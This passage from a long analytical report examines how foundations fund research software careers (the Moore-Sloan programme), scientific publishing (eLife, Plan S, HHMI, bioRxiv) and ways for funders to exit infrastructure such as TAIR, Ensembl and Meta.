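It is less clear that they do. Patricia Brennan of Biohub hopes the fund will become "a lasting, shared foundation for science", but Tom Kalil, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, calls its funds "time-bound". The first 18 grants will run out around the end of 2028. Unless new donors join, the fund has enough money for about one more round.

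## Can grants create careers for people who build research software?

CZI's grants could pay a maintainer for two years but could not provide a job afterwards. Many maintainers work at universities, which have rarely offered a clear career path to research software engineers, who build and maintain software for research. In 2013 the Sloan Foundation and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, a science funder in California, began paying three universities to create that career path.

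### Why universities lose their programmers

Universities mostly promote scientists for publishing papers. The *JENA Computing Initiative WP2 Report* (2025), on computing in European physics, says that physicists who specialise in software spend most of their time on code, but employers often judge them mainly on their papers. The report recommends offering promising software specialists permanent jobs early.

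The consultancy Abt Associates (2019) described the jobs of 28 data scientists, 17 who had research projects of their own and 11 who worked only on other people's. Only four had permanent posts, one of the 17 and three of the 11. But ten of the 17 could apply for grants as principal investigator, the person who leads a funded project, and none of the 11 could. About two in five people in each group relied entirely on grants. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that these jobs offered some security or some independence, but rarely both.

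Companies also pay more than universities. In *Navigating the Everchanging Research Landscape*, Aikat, Atkins and colleagues (2026) still describe competition from industry as a major reason technical staff are expensive for universities to hire and keep.

### What the foundations tried to change

The programme was called the Moore-Sloan Data Science Environments. The University of Washington's *UW, Berkeley, NYU collaborate on $37.8M data science initiative* (2013) confirms the total and says it covered five years. NYU gives its share as $12.6m, a third of the total.

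The foundations first asked 15 universities who on campus was doing inventive work with data and whether university leaders supported it. Advisers cut the list to six, and the foundations' staff visited all six before choosing three. Katz (2019), in *Evaluation of the Moore-Sloan Data Science Environments*, says the foundations looked for commitment and a collaborative culture more than for existing expertise. Professors from the three universities then designed the programme together at a two-day workshop.

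Each campus would have an institute outside the departments. Washington and NYU already had one, and Berkeley used the grant to create one. A department hires people to advance its own subject, so it has little reason to employ a programmer who helps astronomers one month and sociologists the next. An institute could hire that person, give them a respectable title and put them in a central building where researchers from any field could ask for help. The institutes also ran courses and promoted good software practice, such as publishing and documenting code.

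The three universities explain their approach to training in *Creating Institutional Change in Data Science*, written about three years into the programme. Researchers brought a problem to an institute's data scientists and worked on it with them for 10 to 15 weeks. The data scientists offered "free advice rather than free labor", so that researchers could do more of the work themselves once back in their laboratories. The institutes did not charge because people who needed help immediately might have no budget for it.

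The careers would last only if the universities eventually took over the salaries. At that stage, the three universities admitted they had "a much better picture of the needs than of the solutions".

### What each university kept

Katz's evaluation stops in May 2018, near the end of the grant, when the three institutes were in very different positions:

| University | Before the grant | Main new jobs | Secured by May 2018 |
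|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | eScience Institute, founded in 2008 with $1m a year from the state | Data scientists who could lead grants | About $1.75m a year from the state and the university |
| Berkeley | No institute | Research scientists with five years' funding; fellows for one or two years | A place in a new university division, with no promise of money; one faculty post |
| NYU | Center for Data Science, which mainly ran a master's degree | Independent fellows for one to three years; research engineers | Support for two research engineers; master's fees as a likely source of income |

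Washington came closest to creating a career. It paid its data scientists more than universities usually do and gave them back part of any grant they won to spend on their own research. Their number, including some part-time research scientists, rose from seven in 2015 to 12 in 2017, which was enough to run the institute's training programmes and still leave them time for other work. But some saw no clear path to promotion.

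Divided among those 12 people and seven professional staff, the $1.75m comes to $92,000 each, including benefits, with nothing left for the institute's 19 postdoctoral researchers. Katz says the money would cover most of the staff and programmes. That is plausible only because Washington planned to stop funding the postdoctoral posts and was considering sharing more of its scientists with departments, which would pay part of their salaries.

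Berkeley had more trouble. Its executive director left midway through the grant, and the institute took six months to replace him. Fellows said two years was too short, because they had to move on just as they had learned how the institute worked. Research scientists struggled to get permission to lead grants, and one complained of lacking the "first class status" of a professor. By 2018 the institute was busy raising money, and large software projects such as NumPy were paying for part of its research scientists' time.

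Berkeley's institute did change the university in other ways. Its staff helped to create Data 8, an introductory data science course that other universities have adopted. University leaders credited the institute with prompting a major reorganisation that produced the new data science division. *Career Paths and Prospects in Academic Data Science* (Geiger, Mazel-Cabasse and colleagues, 2018) reported a survey of people at all three institutes, and the Berkeley group took the results beyond its own campus by presenting them to the University of California's central administration.

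All but one of NYU's fellows and postdoctoral researchers who went on the job market found faculty posts, and the other joined a company as a data scientist. This was good for them, but the grant had helped young scientists into ordinary academic careers instead of creating a new kind of career. NYU's research engineers, who maintained software and helped other scientists write it, did not want faculty posts. The university agreed to support two of them for the foreseeable future.

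All three institutes needed professors' support, because professors decide whom departments hire. NYU gave professors offices in its centre and could rely on them to be there. Washington counted 33 participating professors in 2015 but only 24 in 2017. Berkeley listed more each year, though one junior fellow guessed that only about 15% visited regularly. Professors at all three said they lacked time, and some at NYU said their department heads saw the institute as a distraction.

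### How much did the grant cause?

Katz concluded that the funding strategy was effective, but the report is not fully independent. She worked for Abt, which the two foundations had hired, and Abt showed a draft to the institutes' leaders and made most of the revisions they suggested. The report is still frank about Berkeley's problems.

The grant's effect is hard to isolate because data science was growing everywhere at the time. Katz's team looked at similar organisations at 17 other universities and found that about half employed data scientists or engineers without this grant. The foundations had also picked universities that were already keen, and these would probably have done more than most without the grant. The three finalists that the foundations rejected would have made a better comparison, though an imperfect one, because Katz heard that some rejected universities had increased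 their own spending to compete for future grants. If so, the comparison would understate the programme's effect.

The best evidence for an effect comes from Washington. A year after Washington won the grant, a local foundation gave the institute there $9.3m for renovation, postdoctoral salaries and new professors' start-up costs. Katz says this gift was directly related to the award. But the institutes at NYU and Washington existed before the grant, and Washington had permanent state money.

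The institutes' own figures are less useful. Their participants reported about $245m in new grants in 2017, more than six times the cost of the whole programme. But that total includes grants to established professors who would have raised money without an institute, and it counts the full value of each multi-year grant in its first year.

Software was no easier to assess. Katz's team examined 234 tools and could not measure the influence of most of them. At Berkeley, 74% of the tools had a score on Libraries.io, a site that rates open-source packages, but only 17% had citations on Google Scholar. At NYU, the figures were 34% and 44%. A promotion committee that looked only at citations would therefore overlook much of Berkeley's work, which was the problem the programme had set out to solve.

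### Spreading the idea to other campuses

The foundations could not afford to repeat the programme at every American university, according to ICANNWiki's *Academic Data Science Alliance (ADSA)*. Another 100 grants of $12.5m would have cost $1.25bn, more than half of Sloan's current assets. Instead, the foundations backed Micaela Parker, an executive director of Washington's institute, to start an association for people who run such institutes.

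The Academic Data Science Alliance (ADSA) was founded in spring 2019 (CSCCE, 2020). Universities pay dues to belong (ADSA member book, 2025), so the alliance has some income besides grants. It is now called the Alliance for Data Science and AI and has more than 70 member institutions (Parker, *Alliance for Data Science and AI (ADSA)*).

The alliance holds a yearly meeting for leaders and runs working groups. With US-RSE, the American association of research software engineers, it produced a guidebook by Van Tuyl, Beck and colleagues (2023), *Hiring, Managing, and Retaining Data Scientists and Research Software Engineers in Academia*. The two organizations announced a formal partnership in March 2025, which US-RSE (2025) said would support career development. The guidebook can help universities write job descriptions, but they still have to find the money for salaries.

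Sloan has also funded open-source programme offices at universities, which advise researchers on matters such as licences and attracting contributors. A small staff can advise far more projects than it could write code for, which matters at a university like Stanford, where there are thousands of projects. But advice alone does not create jobs for the people who maintain software libraries.

### Where the salaries come from now

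Some universities have gone further on their own. Cosden, Holtz and Bretheim (2026) describe how Princeton designed a career structure for its research software engineers after it obtained dedicated money to at least double the group. The prospect of so many hires forced Princeton to decide what the career should look like. It needed job descriptions consistent enough for rapid hiring but flexible enough for very different posts.

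Most campus data science organisations still combine several sources of income. Aikat and colleagues, who include staff of the alliance and of Washington's institute, asked ten of them about their funding. All ten received university money, which made up between 10% and 100% of their budgets. Six had government funding, five had income from tuition or certificates, and five had a little from industry. Only two reported philanthropic funding. The survey was informal and did not cover organisations that had closed, but it suggests that a foundation should expect the university to become the main long-term funder.

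Washington's institute survives on state and university money, federal grants and gifts. It now houses a centre for scientific software engineering that donors support, so philanthropy is again paying for some of this work more than a decade after the first grant. Aikat and colleagues expect universities to have less to give after the 2025 cuts to American research funding. They also report that many universities have asked these organisations to lead the adoption of AI on campus without giving them extra staff or money.

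### What AI coding tools change

Scientists can now ask an AI system for code they would once have requested from a colleague. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) questioned 868 scientists who program for *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, and found that students and less experienced programmers were the most likely to use AI tools.

Inexperienced programmers also tended to report larger gains in productivity, as did those who rarely used testing, code review and version control (software that records every change). The best predictor of how productive people felt was how many lines of generated code they usually accepted at once. Someone who accepts 200 lines at a time will finish a script sooner, but has more code to check and may not know how to check it.

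The survey measured how productive scientists felt, not whether their results were right, and the tools have improved since, so it can't show that AI has made research code worse. But it suggests that research software engineers may spend less time writing routine code for others and more time testing and reviewing code that others have generated with AI. A university that promotes people only for writing new programs would overlook that work too.

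### Paying for people, projects or institutions

A project grant is the quickest way to rescue a particular software library. If its only maintainer is about to leave, a new university career path will come years too late. A fellowship lets someone build tools without worrying about the next paper, but the university loses its investment when the fellow leaves, as usually happened at NYU.

Projects also need staff to support them. NYU offered teams up to $25,000 to pay a student or postdoctoral researcher for a semester, then ended the scheme partly because it had too few data scientists to work with the teams. Berkeley had to cut a similar scheme to three projects, the most that one research scientist could supervise. Washington kept its version going because it had a larger permanent staff.

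Changing an institution costs more and takes longer, but it can create salaries that continue after the grant ends. If the state still paid Washington's institute $1m a year in 2018, the university had added about $750,000 a year. If the foundations had instead put Washington's $12.5m into an endowment and spent 4% a year, it would have produced $500,000 annually. The grant therefore did better than an endowment if it caused at least two-thirds of the university's increase, and it also paid for five years of work.

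The programme as a whole did less well by this measure. An endowment of $37.8m would produce about $1.5m a year. Washington's $750,000 and NYU's two engineers, at $200,000 each, come to $1.15m, and Berkeley's one faculty post would not bring the total to $1.5m. An endowment is also safer, because a university can cancel a post when its budget shrinks. But it would have paid for only $7.5m of work in the first five years, a fifth of what the three universities had to spend.

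## Can funders rebuild scientific publishing?

The promotion committees that overlook research software usually count papers, and many also care which journals published them. So besides distributing results, journals give committees a quick way to judge scientists whose work they have no time to read. Funders have found it much easier to replace journals as a way to distribute results than as a way to judge scientists.

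Funders also have a financial reason to care about this kind of infrastructure. They pay for the research, and scientists write the papers and usually review each other's work for free. Publishers then sell the results back to universities through library subscriptions. Cancer Research UK's *Why we won’t be funding open access publishing any more* (2026) puts the profit margins of some large publishers at nearly 40%.

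### A journal of their own

In June 2011 HHMI, Wellcome and the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, announced support for a new journal for biology and medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Leading research organisations announce top-tier, open access journal* promised that working scientists would make quick decisions on submissions. The journal, eLife, published its first research in 2012. It was open access, meaning that anyone could read it for free. Its founders hoped it would compete with *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, the most prestigious journals in the life sciences.

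eLife charged authors nothing at first. *Open access journal eLife introduces author fee* (Else, 2016) reported that the founders gave £18m for the first five years, then pledged just under £25m to fund the journal up to 2021. By 2016 eLife expected more than 8,000 manuscripts a year, and each extra paper added costs, mostly payments to editors.

From January 2017, eLife charged $2,500 (about £1,930 at the time) for each paper it accepted. It expected to spend £3,147 per paper, so the fee would cover about 61% of the cost. The founders still paid for staff, technology and marketing. eLife could have charged for submissions, but thought that would be unfair to authors whose papers it rejected. Charging only for accepted papers means that their authors also help pay for the time editors spend on rejected ones.

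In their third round of funding, the founders decided to pay for new publishing methods and stop subsidising the journal's basic operation. eLife's *Changes to our publication fee* announced that the fee would rise to $3,000 in April 2021, with a full waiver for anyone who asked. eLife hoped that fees would cover its publishing costs by 2022, but in 2025 the fees still fell well short.

### Review without a verdict

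In 2023 eLife stopped deciding whether to accept or reject papers after peer review. It reviews only preprints, which are papers their authors have already posted online. eLife publishes every preprint its editors send for review, along with the reviewers' comments and a short assessment. The assessment rates the importance of the findings from "useful" to "landmark" and the strength of the evidence from "inadequate" to "exceptional". The authors can then revise the paper and choose when to declare it final.

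This saves authors from submitting a paper to one journal after another until they find reviewers who like it. Readers can also see when a paper makes an important claim on weak evidence, which an ordinary acceptance would hide. But eLife's editors still turn away most submissions before review. *Scientific Publishing*, a 2026 eLife editorial, admits that the journal should have explained sooner how its editors choose which papers to review.

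In October 2024 eLife learned that it would lose its impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Clarivate, which calculates impact factors, objected to the new model, and eLife refused to change it. Many universities judge scientists by the impact factors of the journals they publish in, although a journal's average is a poor guide to any one paper.

The figures for the following year come from Rodgers and Pattinson, who work for eLife, and from eLife's *Annual Report* for 2025.

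| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 6,396 | 2,853 | −55% |
| Papers sent for review | 1,719 | 1,013 | −41% |
| Income from fees | £2.89m | £2.26m | −22% |
| Income from grants | £3.60m | £2.86m | −20% |
| Total income | £6.63m | £5.21m | −21% |
| Total spending | £6.49m | £5.10m | −21% |

The timing suggests that authors objected to losing the impact factor more than to the new model. Under the new model, eLife received about 508 submissions a month in the last 11 months of 2023 and 533 a month in 2024. In 2025, after it lost the impact factor, it received 238 a month. The model may have put off some authors earlier, since eLife had expected more than 8,000 manuscripts in 2016, or more than 660 a month.

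Submissions to eLife fell by 18% in the UK, 40% in the United States, 75% in Italy and 80% in China. The journal's rules were the same everywhere, so the differences probably reflect how much employers in each country rely on impact factors. More than 100 institutions and funders, over 95% of those that answered eLife's inquiry, said they would still consider eLife papers when they evaluated researchers. American scientists may still have had reason to worry, because sympathetic institutions were probably more likely to answer and a university's official policy doesn't bind every member of a hiring committee.

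Rodgers and Pattinson argue that eLife mostly lost weaker papers, citing the rise in the share of submissions its editors sent for review, from 27% to 35% in 2025. They may be right, but the editors may also have become less strict because they had fewer papers to choose from. At the old rate, they would have sent about 770 papers for review instead of 1,013. The reviewers' ratings stayed much the same, which is mildly reassuring, though reviewers may judge a paper against others they have recently seen in the same journal.

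eLife says it has shown that a journal can survive without an impact factor, and it did record a surplus of £109,000 in 2025. It needed grants for 55% of its income, however. Fees covered only 59% of what it spent on publishing, down from 65% in 2024. Publishing cost about £3,800 per reviewed paper, compared with £2,600 the year before, because many costs did not fall with the number of papers. eLife also had to cut its magazine and its work with the research community.

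Wellcome still funds eLife. In 2026 it granted £2.4m over three years for eLife Pathways, which builds publishing software for eLife and other organisations. One planned tool would let any open-access journal produce papers for free in a standard machine-readable format. The software could remain useful even if few other journals copy how eLife reviews papers.

### Plan S sets conditions

A funder can also influence publishing without owning a journal, by setting rules for how its grantees publish. Wellcome and NIH did this when they required rapid release of genome data. In September 2018, a group of mostly European research funders launched Plan S, which required immediate open access to papers from the work they funded. Wellcome joined the group, cOAlition S, that November. HHMI joined in October 2020, according to *Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) Announces Open Access Publishing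 Policy* (Price, 2020).

The funders began applying the rules in 2021. An author could comply in three ways:

- Publish in a journal that makes all its papers free to read, whether or not it charges authors.
- Publish in a subscription journal covered by a transitional deal, in which the publisher commits to moving towards full open access.
- Publish in any journal, but keep the right to post the accepted manuscript in a public repository immediately.

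Wellcome used to let authors wait six months before making a paper free to read. infoDOCKET's *Wellcome Trust releases updated open access policy* (2018) describes how Wellcome ended that delay and required the CC BY licence, which lets anyone reuse a paper, including for profit, if they credit the authors. From January 2022, HHMI required the same licence and free access on the day of publication.

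Transitional deals covered hybrid journals, which charge libraries to subscribe and also charge authors who want their papers to be free to read. Suppose a university pays a publisher £1m a year in subscriptions, and its scientists publish 200 papers a year in the publisher's journals at £2,500 each. That adds £500,000, and unless the publisher lowers the subscription, the university and its funders pay twice. A transitional deal might cover both reading and publishing for £1.2m. In theory, the publisher would make more of its papers free each year until they all were, and it would no longer sell subscriptions.

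Wellcome treated these deals as temporary. From 2021 it paid fees at hybrid journals only under an approved arrangement, and since January 2025 it has paid them only at fully open journals, according to guidance from the University of Leicester. cOAlition S also said it would stop supporting the deals after 2024. But universities and publishers find them useful, and an evaluation the coalition commissioned predicted that they would continue for some time.

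### Did Plan S make more papers free?

For that evaluation, de Castro, Herb and colleagues (2024), in *Galvanising the Open Access Community*, compared funders that had adopted Plan S with funders that had not. They measured how much each group's share of open papers had grown:

effect = (Plan S funders' share after − before) − (other funders' share after − before)

If the Plan S group had risen from 75% to 87% and the other group from 50% to 62%, both would have gained 12 points, and the estimated effect would be zero. In the actual data, most Plan S funders had large increases, but as a group they did not gain significantly more than the others.

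The consultants gave two reasons why this test might miss a real effect. Many of the policies applied only to grants from 2021 onwards, and research takes time to produce papers. The Plan S funders also started with much higher shares of open papers, so they had less room to grow. A funder already at 90% can gain at most ten points. Both reasons are sound, but neither is evidence that there was an effect. The coalition paid for the study, which makes this unflattering result easier to trust.

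Open-access publishing in hybrid journals did grow markedly among Plan S funders. The funders had wanted scientists to keep a wide choice of journals, so they allowed deals that kept the familiar ones available. This made the rules easier to follow but did little to weaken the journals' prestige. Most researchers were hardly aware of Plan S, according to de Castro and colleagues, which suggests that librarians and university managers did much of the work of complying. Interviewees in the study did credit Plan S with getting publishers to negotiate and involving university leaders.

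The coalition also failed to attract enough funders in Asia and Latin America. It therefore had less control over publishing than Wellcome and NIH had over genome sequencing, and a journal that ignored Plan S could still find plenty of authors with other funders.

### Who pays, and who is shut out

Publication fees make papers free to read, but they can stop scientists without grants from publishing. They also give journals a reason to lower their standards, since a journal funded by fees earns nothing from a paper it rejects. Gareth Leng, a professor who commented on Cancer Research UK's announcement, argued that this had enabled vanity publishing.

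Defenders of fees reply that funders can pay them and that journals can waive them for authors who have no money. eLife offered waivers to anyone who asked. But if a paper costs $2,000 to publish and one author in five pays nothing, the other four must pay $2,500 each to cover the cost. Scientists may also dislike asking for charity, or may not know that waivers are available.

Some arrangements avoid charging the author. A university can pay eLife a fixed amount to let its scientists publish as many papers there as they like for two years. Imperial College London and the University of Sheffield were the first two leading British universities to sign up. These deals help scientists whose universities can afford them. "Diamond" journals, which charge neither readers nor authors, are fairer, but they need a permanent subsidy from a university, a government or a foundation, and so face the maintenance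 problem again.

Some funders have decided that publishing fees are too high. Cancer Research UK, which had followed the Plan S model, announced in April 2026 that it would stop paying any publishing costs, to save £5.2m over three years. It objected mainly to paying hybrid journals to publish papers while universities still paid to read those journals. Its scientists must still make their papers free to read, but those without other money for fees can publish behind a paywall and release a free copy after six months. Wellcome had abolished that delay.

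Gunther Eysenbach of JMIR Publications replied that the charity was "throwing out the baby with the bathwater". His company's journals are all open access, so it has no subscriptions to sell, and it charges a median fee of about $2,000. He wrote that the charity should ban its scientists from publishing in hybrid journals if it objected to paying twice, and cap fees if it thought they were too high. He has a direct interest, but he is right that a ban would end the double payment without taking money from fully open journals.

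The charity told other critics that most researchers can read new papers through their universities' subscriptions. That may be true in Britain, but Blessing Onyima, another commenter, wrote that most African universities do not pay for journals and that the decision would make access there even harder. Replacing fees with subscriptions does little to help scientists at those universities, because both are barriers for them.

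Caps on fees may be gaining support. Library Learning Space (2026) reported in February that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had drafted a rule against paying to publish in the roughly 30 journals with the highest fees, including *Nature Communications*, and that NIH was also considering limits. Because Chinese scientists publish so many papers, the rule could put more pressure on prices than one British charity can.

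### HHMI turns to preprints

HHMI's 2022 policy achieved its aim. *Immediate Access to Research*, the policy that replaced it on 1 January 2026, says nearly all of the institute's published research had become free to read and reuse. But HHMI's scientists still faced high fees, long delays and journals that did not explain how they chose papers.

Under the new rules, HHMI's scientists must post their main research papers as preprints, with a CC BY licence, by the day they submit them to a journal. If reviewers' comments or new results lead to substantial changes, the scientists must post a revised version. They can still publish in any journal, but they can no longer use HHMI's money for fees at hybrid journals.

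HHMI's policy is inconsistent about paying fees to fully open journals. One sentence ends the payments on 31 December 2026, and the next continues them "until further notice". The second is probably current, because *HHMI- Immediate Access to Research Policy*, a forum post that quotes the passage, has only that version. HHMI plans to replace these fees within one or two years with central payments for publishers' services, including peer review of preprints.

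The most important change is that HHMI now treats the latest preprint as the official version of a paper when it reviews an investigator or a Janelia group leader, even if a journal has since published the paper. This removes some of the reward for getting into a famous journal, though reviewers can still find out where a paper appeared and may be impressed.

### bioRxiv and its new owner

HHMI could make this change because biologists already had somewhere to post preprints. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a research institute in New York, launched bioRxiv in 2013 and a sister site for medicine, medRxiv, in 2019. CZI began supporting bioRxiv in 2017. By early 2025 the two sites held more than 325,000 papers, according to Biohub's *Introducing openRxiv*.

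In March 2025 the laboratory moved bioRxiv and medRxiv to openRxiv, a new nonprofit, and CZI gave it $16m. infoDOCKET's *openRxiv launch to sustain and expand preprint sharing* (2025) describes openRxiv as independent of any single funder, but Slashdot's *Preprint Sites bioRxiv and medRxiv Launch New Era of Independence*, quoting *Nature*, calls CZI the sites' main financial backer. The handoff had only begun. The first chairman of openRxiv's board, Scott Fraser, was also a CZI vice president, and he said the goal was for openRxiv to belong to the whole community instead of being a CZI project.

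openRxiv also thanks Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, the Sergey Brin Family Foundation, the Robert Lourie Foundation and nine universities and research organisations, among them Stanford, MIT and Imperial College London, for current or past support. It does not list how much each gave. Universities have a good reason to contribute, because their scientists post and read the papers, but they would get the same service if they paid nothing.

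Preprints have made results available sooner without making journals unnecessary. Rodgers and Pattinson report that about 80% of the papers on the two sites later appear in a peer-reviewed journal, on average 250 days after the preprint. Readers therefore get these results about eight months earlier. Rodgers and Pattinson compare this delay with eLife's median of 96 days from submission to a reviewed preprint, but the comparison overstates eLife's speed advantage because the 250 days include revisions and often a rejection by another journal.

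### Owning, requiring and subsidising

Owning a journal gave the funders the most freedom to experiment. A commercial publisher would probably not have given up an impact factor on principle. eLife was well known enough to try it because its founders had paid for years of work on the journal. But they could not stop authors from sending their next paper elsewhere. In 2025 eLife published about 84 reviewed papers a month, far too few to change how biologists publish.

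Open-access mandates reached many more papers, since scientists who want another grant have to comply. The mandates let more people read those papers, and scientists had little reason to resist as long as they could still publish in the journals that helped their careers. Banning hybrid journals from the start of Plan S would have tested how much funders could demand, but it might also have lost the support of the universities that had to enforce the plan.

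Subsidizing bioRxiv required the least change from scientists. They could post a paper, get credit for it early and still submit it to *Nature*, so preprints spread even though most funders didn't require them. But because scientists could still submit to journals, bioRxiv's growth did not force hiring committees to change how they judge candidates.

HHMI's new policy goes further because it changes how an employer judges scientists, which neither Plan S nor eLife could do. But it applies only to HHMI's own reviews, and most of the students and postdoctoral researchers in its laboratories will eventually look for work elsewhere, as will the Janelia group leaders who are losing their laboratories. A university hiring committee in Milan or Shanghai may still ask which journals they have published in.

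## How can a funder leave without the infrastructure failing?

CZI helped bioRxiv and medRxiv move to a new nonprofit, openRxiv, but remained their main funder. To leave completely, a funder has to find others who will pay for the resource, give it enough money to last, or accept that it will close.

### Eight kinds of exit

| Exit | Who has to pay | What access users may lose | Common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
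| Closure | Nobody, beyond the cost of storing an archive | The service and all updates | Users get little notice and no copy |
| Tapering | New backers, who pay more each year | None, if their money arrives on time | Staff leave before it does |
| Member fees | Institutions | Outsiders wait for new data and have no vote | Institutions wait for the free release |
| User fees | Researchers, libraries and companies | Non-payers lose recent data or some tools | There are too few users to cover the cost |
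| Endowment | The departing funder, all at once | None | Costs rise faster than the investments |
| Public takeover | Government | Usually none | No agency has a budget for it, or a later government cuts it |
| New nonprofit | Donors and institutions | None at first | The old funder remains the largest donor |
| Pooled fund | Several funders together | None | Grants are still short, and any funder can leave |

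Most exits combine several of these. The After Sloan-V project is selling memberships partly to attract foundations, and UK Biobank charges researchers to use its platform but still needs grants to support it. The Open Source for Science Fund is a pooled fund but still needs new donors. A taper only sets a timetable, so it has to lead to one of the other exits.

### What a taper and an endowment cost

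Suppose a resource costs $1m a year to run, and its funder pays 100% of that in the first year, then 75%, 50% and 25%.

| Year | Funder pays | Others must find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 2 | $750,000 | $250,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 4 | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The funder spends $2.5m, the same as paying the full cost for two and a half years and then stopping. Others have to find $1.5m over the first four years and $1m in every year after that. A team that has raised nothing by the start of year two must cut its spending by a quarter. It may then lose the people who know the resource best when it needs them to attract new funders.

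An endowment removes the need for new backers, but it is expensive. If upkeep costs $500,000 a year and the endowment can pay out 4% of its value annually while keeping up with inflation, it needs $500,000 ÷ 0.04, or $12.5m. If it can safely pay out only 3%, it needs $16.7m. Upkeep is mostly salaries, and if these grow one percentage point faster than inflation each year, an endowment paying out 4% also needs $500,000 ÷ (0.04 − 0.01), or $16.7m. Endowing the $1m resource would cost at least $25m, ten times as much as the taper.

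A funder could also pay for a long but limited period. With a return of 4% above inflation, $6.8m would provide $500,000 a year for 20 years and then run out. This costs slightly more than half as much as a permanent endowment, and it suits a database that scientists may not want in 2050.

### TAIR: from a public grant to subscriptions

Plant biologists study a small weed called *Arabidopsis thaliana* the way other biologists study fruit flies. The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR), founded in 1999, employs curators who read new papers and record what each of the plant's genes does. Three consecutive grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for nearly all of TAIR's work. In 2009 the staff learned that NSF would cut the funding by 25% a year and end it in 2013 (Reiser, Berardini and colleagues, *Sustainable funding for biocuration*, 2016).

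NSF and a British research council then funded a new portal, Araport, that combined *Arabidopsis* data from many sources. Araport relied on TAIR for most of its curated gene summaries and names, and did not replace TAIR's curators. Public funders had stopped paying for TAIR's upkeep, but they paid for a new project in the same field.

TAIR's four remaining staff founded a nonprofit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, in September 2013. Grant's *Plant Data, for a Price* reported that TAIR would start charging in October, but Phoenix began collecting subscriptions only in January 2014. The grant had ended by then, so four years' notice was barely enough.

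Phoenix had considered other ways to raise money. Dryad, a repository for the data behind published papers, charges for deposits, but a deposit fee would have raised little for TAIR because its own curators enter most of its data. The staff had also tried asking companies for voluntary support, and concluded that gifts always bring in less than a compulsory fee and reward free riders. The preprint site arXiv had a similar experience, and its membership dues covered only about a third of its costs.

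Phoenix estimated each institution's share of all visits to TAIR and charged it roughly that share of the revenue TAIR needed, with discounts for countries and groups of universities. If TAIR needed $1m a year, a university with 0.5% of the visits would pay about $5,000. Charging by size would have been less fair, because Dartmouth College used TAIR heavily while the much larger Florida State University did not.

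TAIR releases new data to subscribers every week and to everyone else a year later. Its original rules also let non-subscribers view a few recent pages a month, and gave free access to students whose courses used TAIR and to researchers in the poorest countries.

Within a year subscriptions were bringing in $860,000 annually, close to TAIR's budget when it began. Visits fell by only 2% between autumn 2013 and autumn 2015, and 98% of academic institutions renewed their subscriptions. Reiser and colleagues work for Phoenix, so they were assessing their own model, but a failing service would be unlikely to have figures like these.

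Total visits can hide the people who lost access, though, because the total would hardly change if a small college gave up on TAIR. By October 2015, about half of the 120 institutions that used TAIR most had bought their own subscriptions, compared with a tenth of the 456 that used it least. National and group subscriptions covered some of the rest.

Sloan did not pay for TAIR's switch to subscriptions. The Sloan Foundation's *Phoenix Bioinformatics* (2015) records a grant of $498,945, made more than a year after subscriptions began, to turn TAIR's paywall into software that other databases could use. The Sloan Foundation's *Phoenix Bioinformatics* (2016) lists another $814,300 to support Phoenix while it carried out a business plan meant to make it independent within two years. Yet the Sloan Foundation's *Phoenix Bioinformatics* (2022) shows a further grant for its computer systems and strategic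 planning. Subscriptions could support TAIR, but Phoenix apparently needed longer to build a service for other databases.

TAIR has now lasted 12 years on this model. *Recent major changes to TAIR* (Reiser, Proia and colleagues, 2026) reports that subscriptions have paid for curation and a new website, although the curators get less done than they did at the peak of NSF funding. TAIR had no grant for its latest revision of the *Arabidopsis* genome and depended on more than 100 volunteer scientists. The revision took about 30 months instead of the expected 14.

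Between October 2015 and August 2025, the number of subscribing institutions rose from 146 to 220, but subscribing companies fell from ten to five and subscribing countries from two to one. *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024* (2024) attributes 25% of subscription revenue to national subscriptions, so losing the last country could leave a large gap in revenue.

Public money still pays for much of TAIR, because most subscriptions come from universities and governments. NSF passed part of its bill to university libraries and other countries. This is fairer, since most of TAIR's users are outside the United States, but cuts to research budgets can still reduce TAIR's income if libraries decide not to renew.

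### Ensembl: a public host with a private funder

Ensembl, which began in January 2000, is a free website where biologists look up genes and compare the genomes of different species. Ensembl's *Acknowledgements* (2009) names Wellcome as the website's primary funder, through grants to the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) and support for the Sanger Institute on the same campus. The Sanger Institute was a partner in Ensembl until 2016.

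EMBL-EBI is part of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which its member governments own and fund. According to EMBL-EBI's *Funding at the EBI*, which describes its finances in 2006, those governments generally provided 40–50% of the institute's money. That contribution does not mean they had taken over Ensembl's costs.

Wellcome has not left Ensembl. Ensembl's *Acknowledgements* (2026) still lists Wellcome as the majority funder. The US National Institutes of Health, a British research council, the European Union, EMBL itself and several others pay for the rest. 360Giving's *EMBL* counts 80 Wellcome grants across all of EMBL-EBI's work since October 2000, worth £158.6m, or about £6.3m a year. Wellcome also provides EMBL-EBI's premises, according to re3data, a directory of data repositories.

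A public institute therefore runs Ensembl, while Wellcome provides more than half of Ensembl's budget. Wellcome may be content with this, since anyone can use Ensembl for free and its staff have a large, stable employer. But if Wellcome left, other funders would have to replace that money, and EMBL's governments have not publicly promised to do this. A foundation that hopes for a public takeover needs public funders to commit money, as well as a public institute to run the infrastructure.

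### Meta: a closure in five months

In January 2017, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) agreed to buy Meta, a Canadian company whose software used AI to help scientists keep up with new papers (*CZI to Boost Scientific Research with AI-powered Meta*, 2017). Biomedicine alone produced more than 4,000 papers a day. Meta had charged a subscription, according to IT Business, but no longer intended to profit from its search engine. Making the search engine free opened it to more scientists, but probably left it dependent on CZI.

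On 28 October 2021, Facebook renamed itself Meta. The same day, CZI announced that it would close the search engine on 31 March 2022. Vice's *Zuckerberg's Foundation Kills Meta Science Company on Day of Facebook Rebrand* reports that a CZI spokesman said the search engine's assets were going to Facebook but gave no details of the deal. Quartz's *Facebook has the Meta handle on Twitter but not Instagram* describes an agreement to transfer the brand.

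CZI said it closed the search engine because it was "focusing" its efforts. It may well have wanted to stop running it anyway, but the timing suggests that the name influenced when it closed. Zuckerberg controlled Facebook and jointly ran CZI, which was a good reason to publish the terms.

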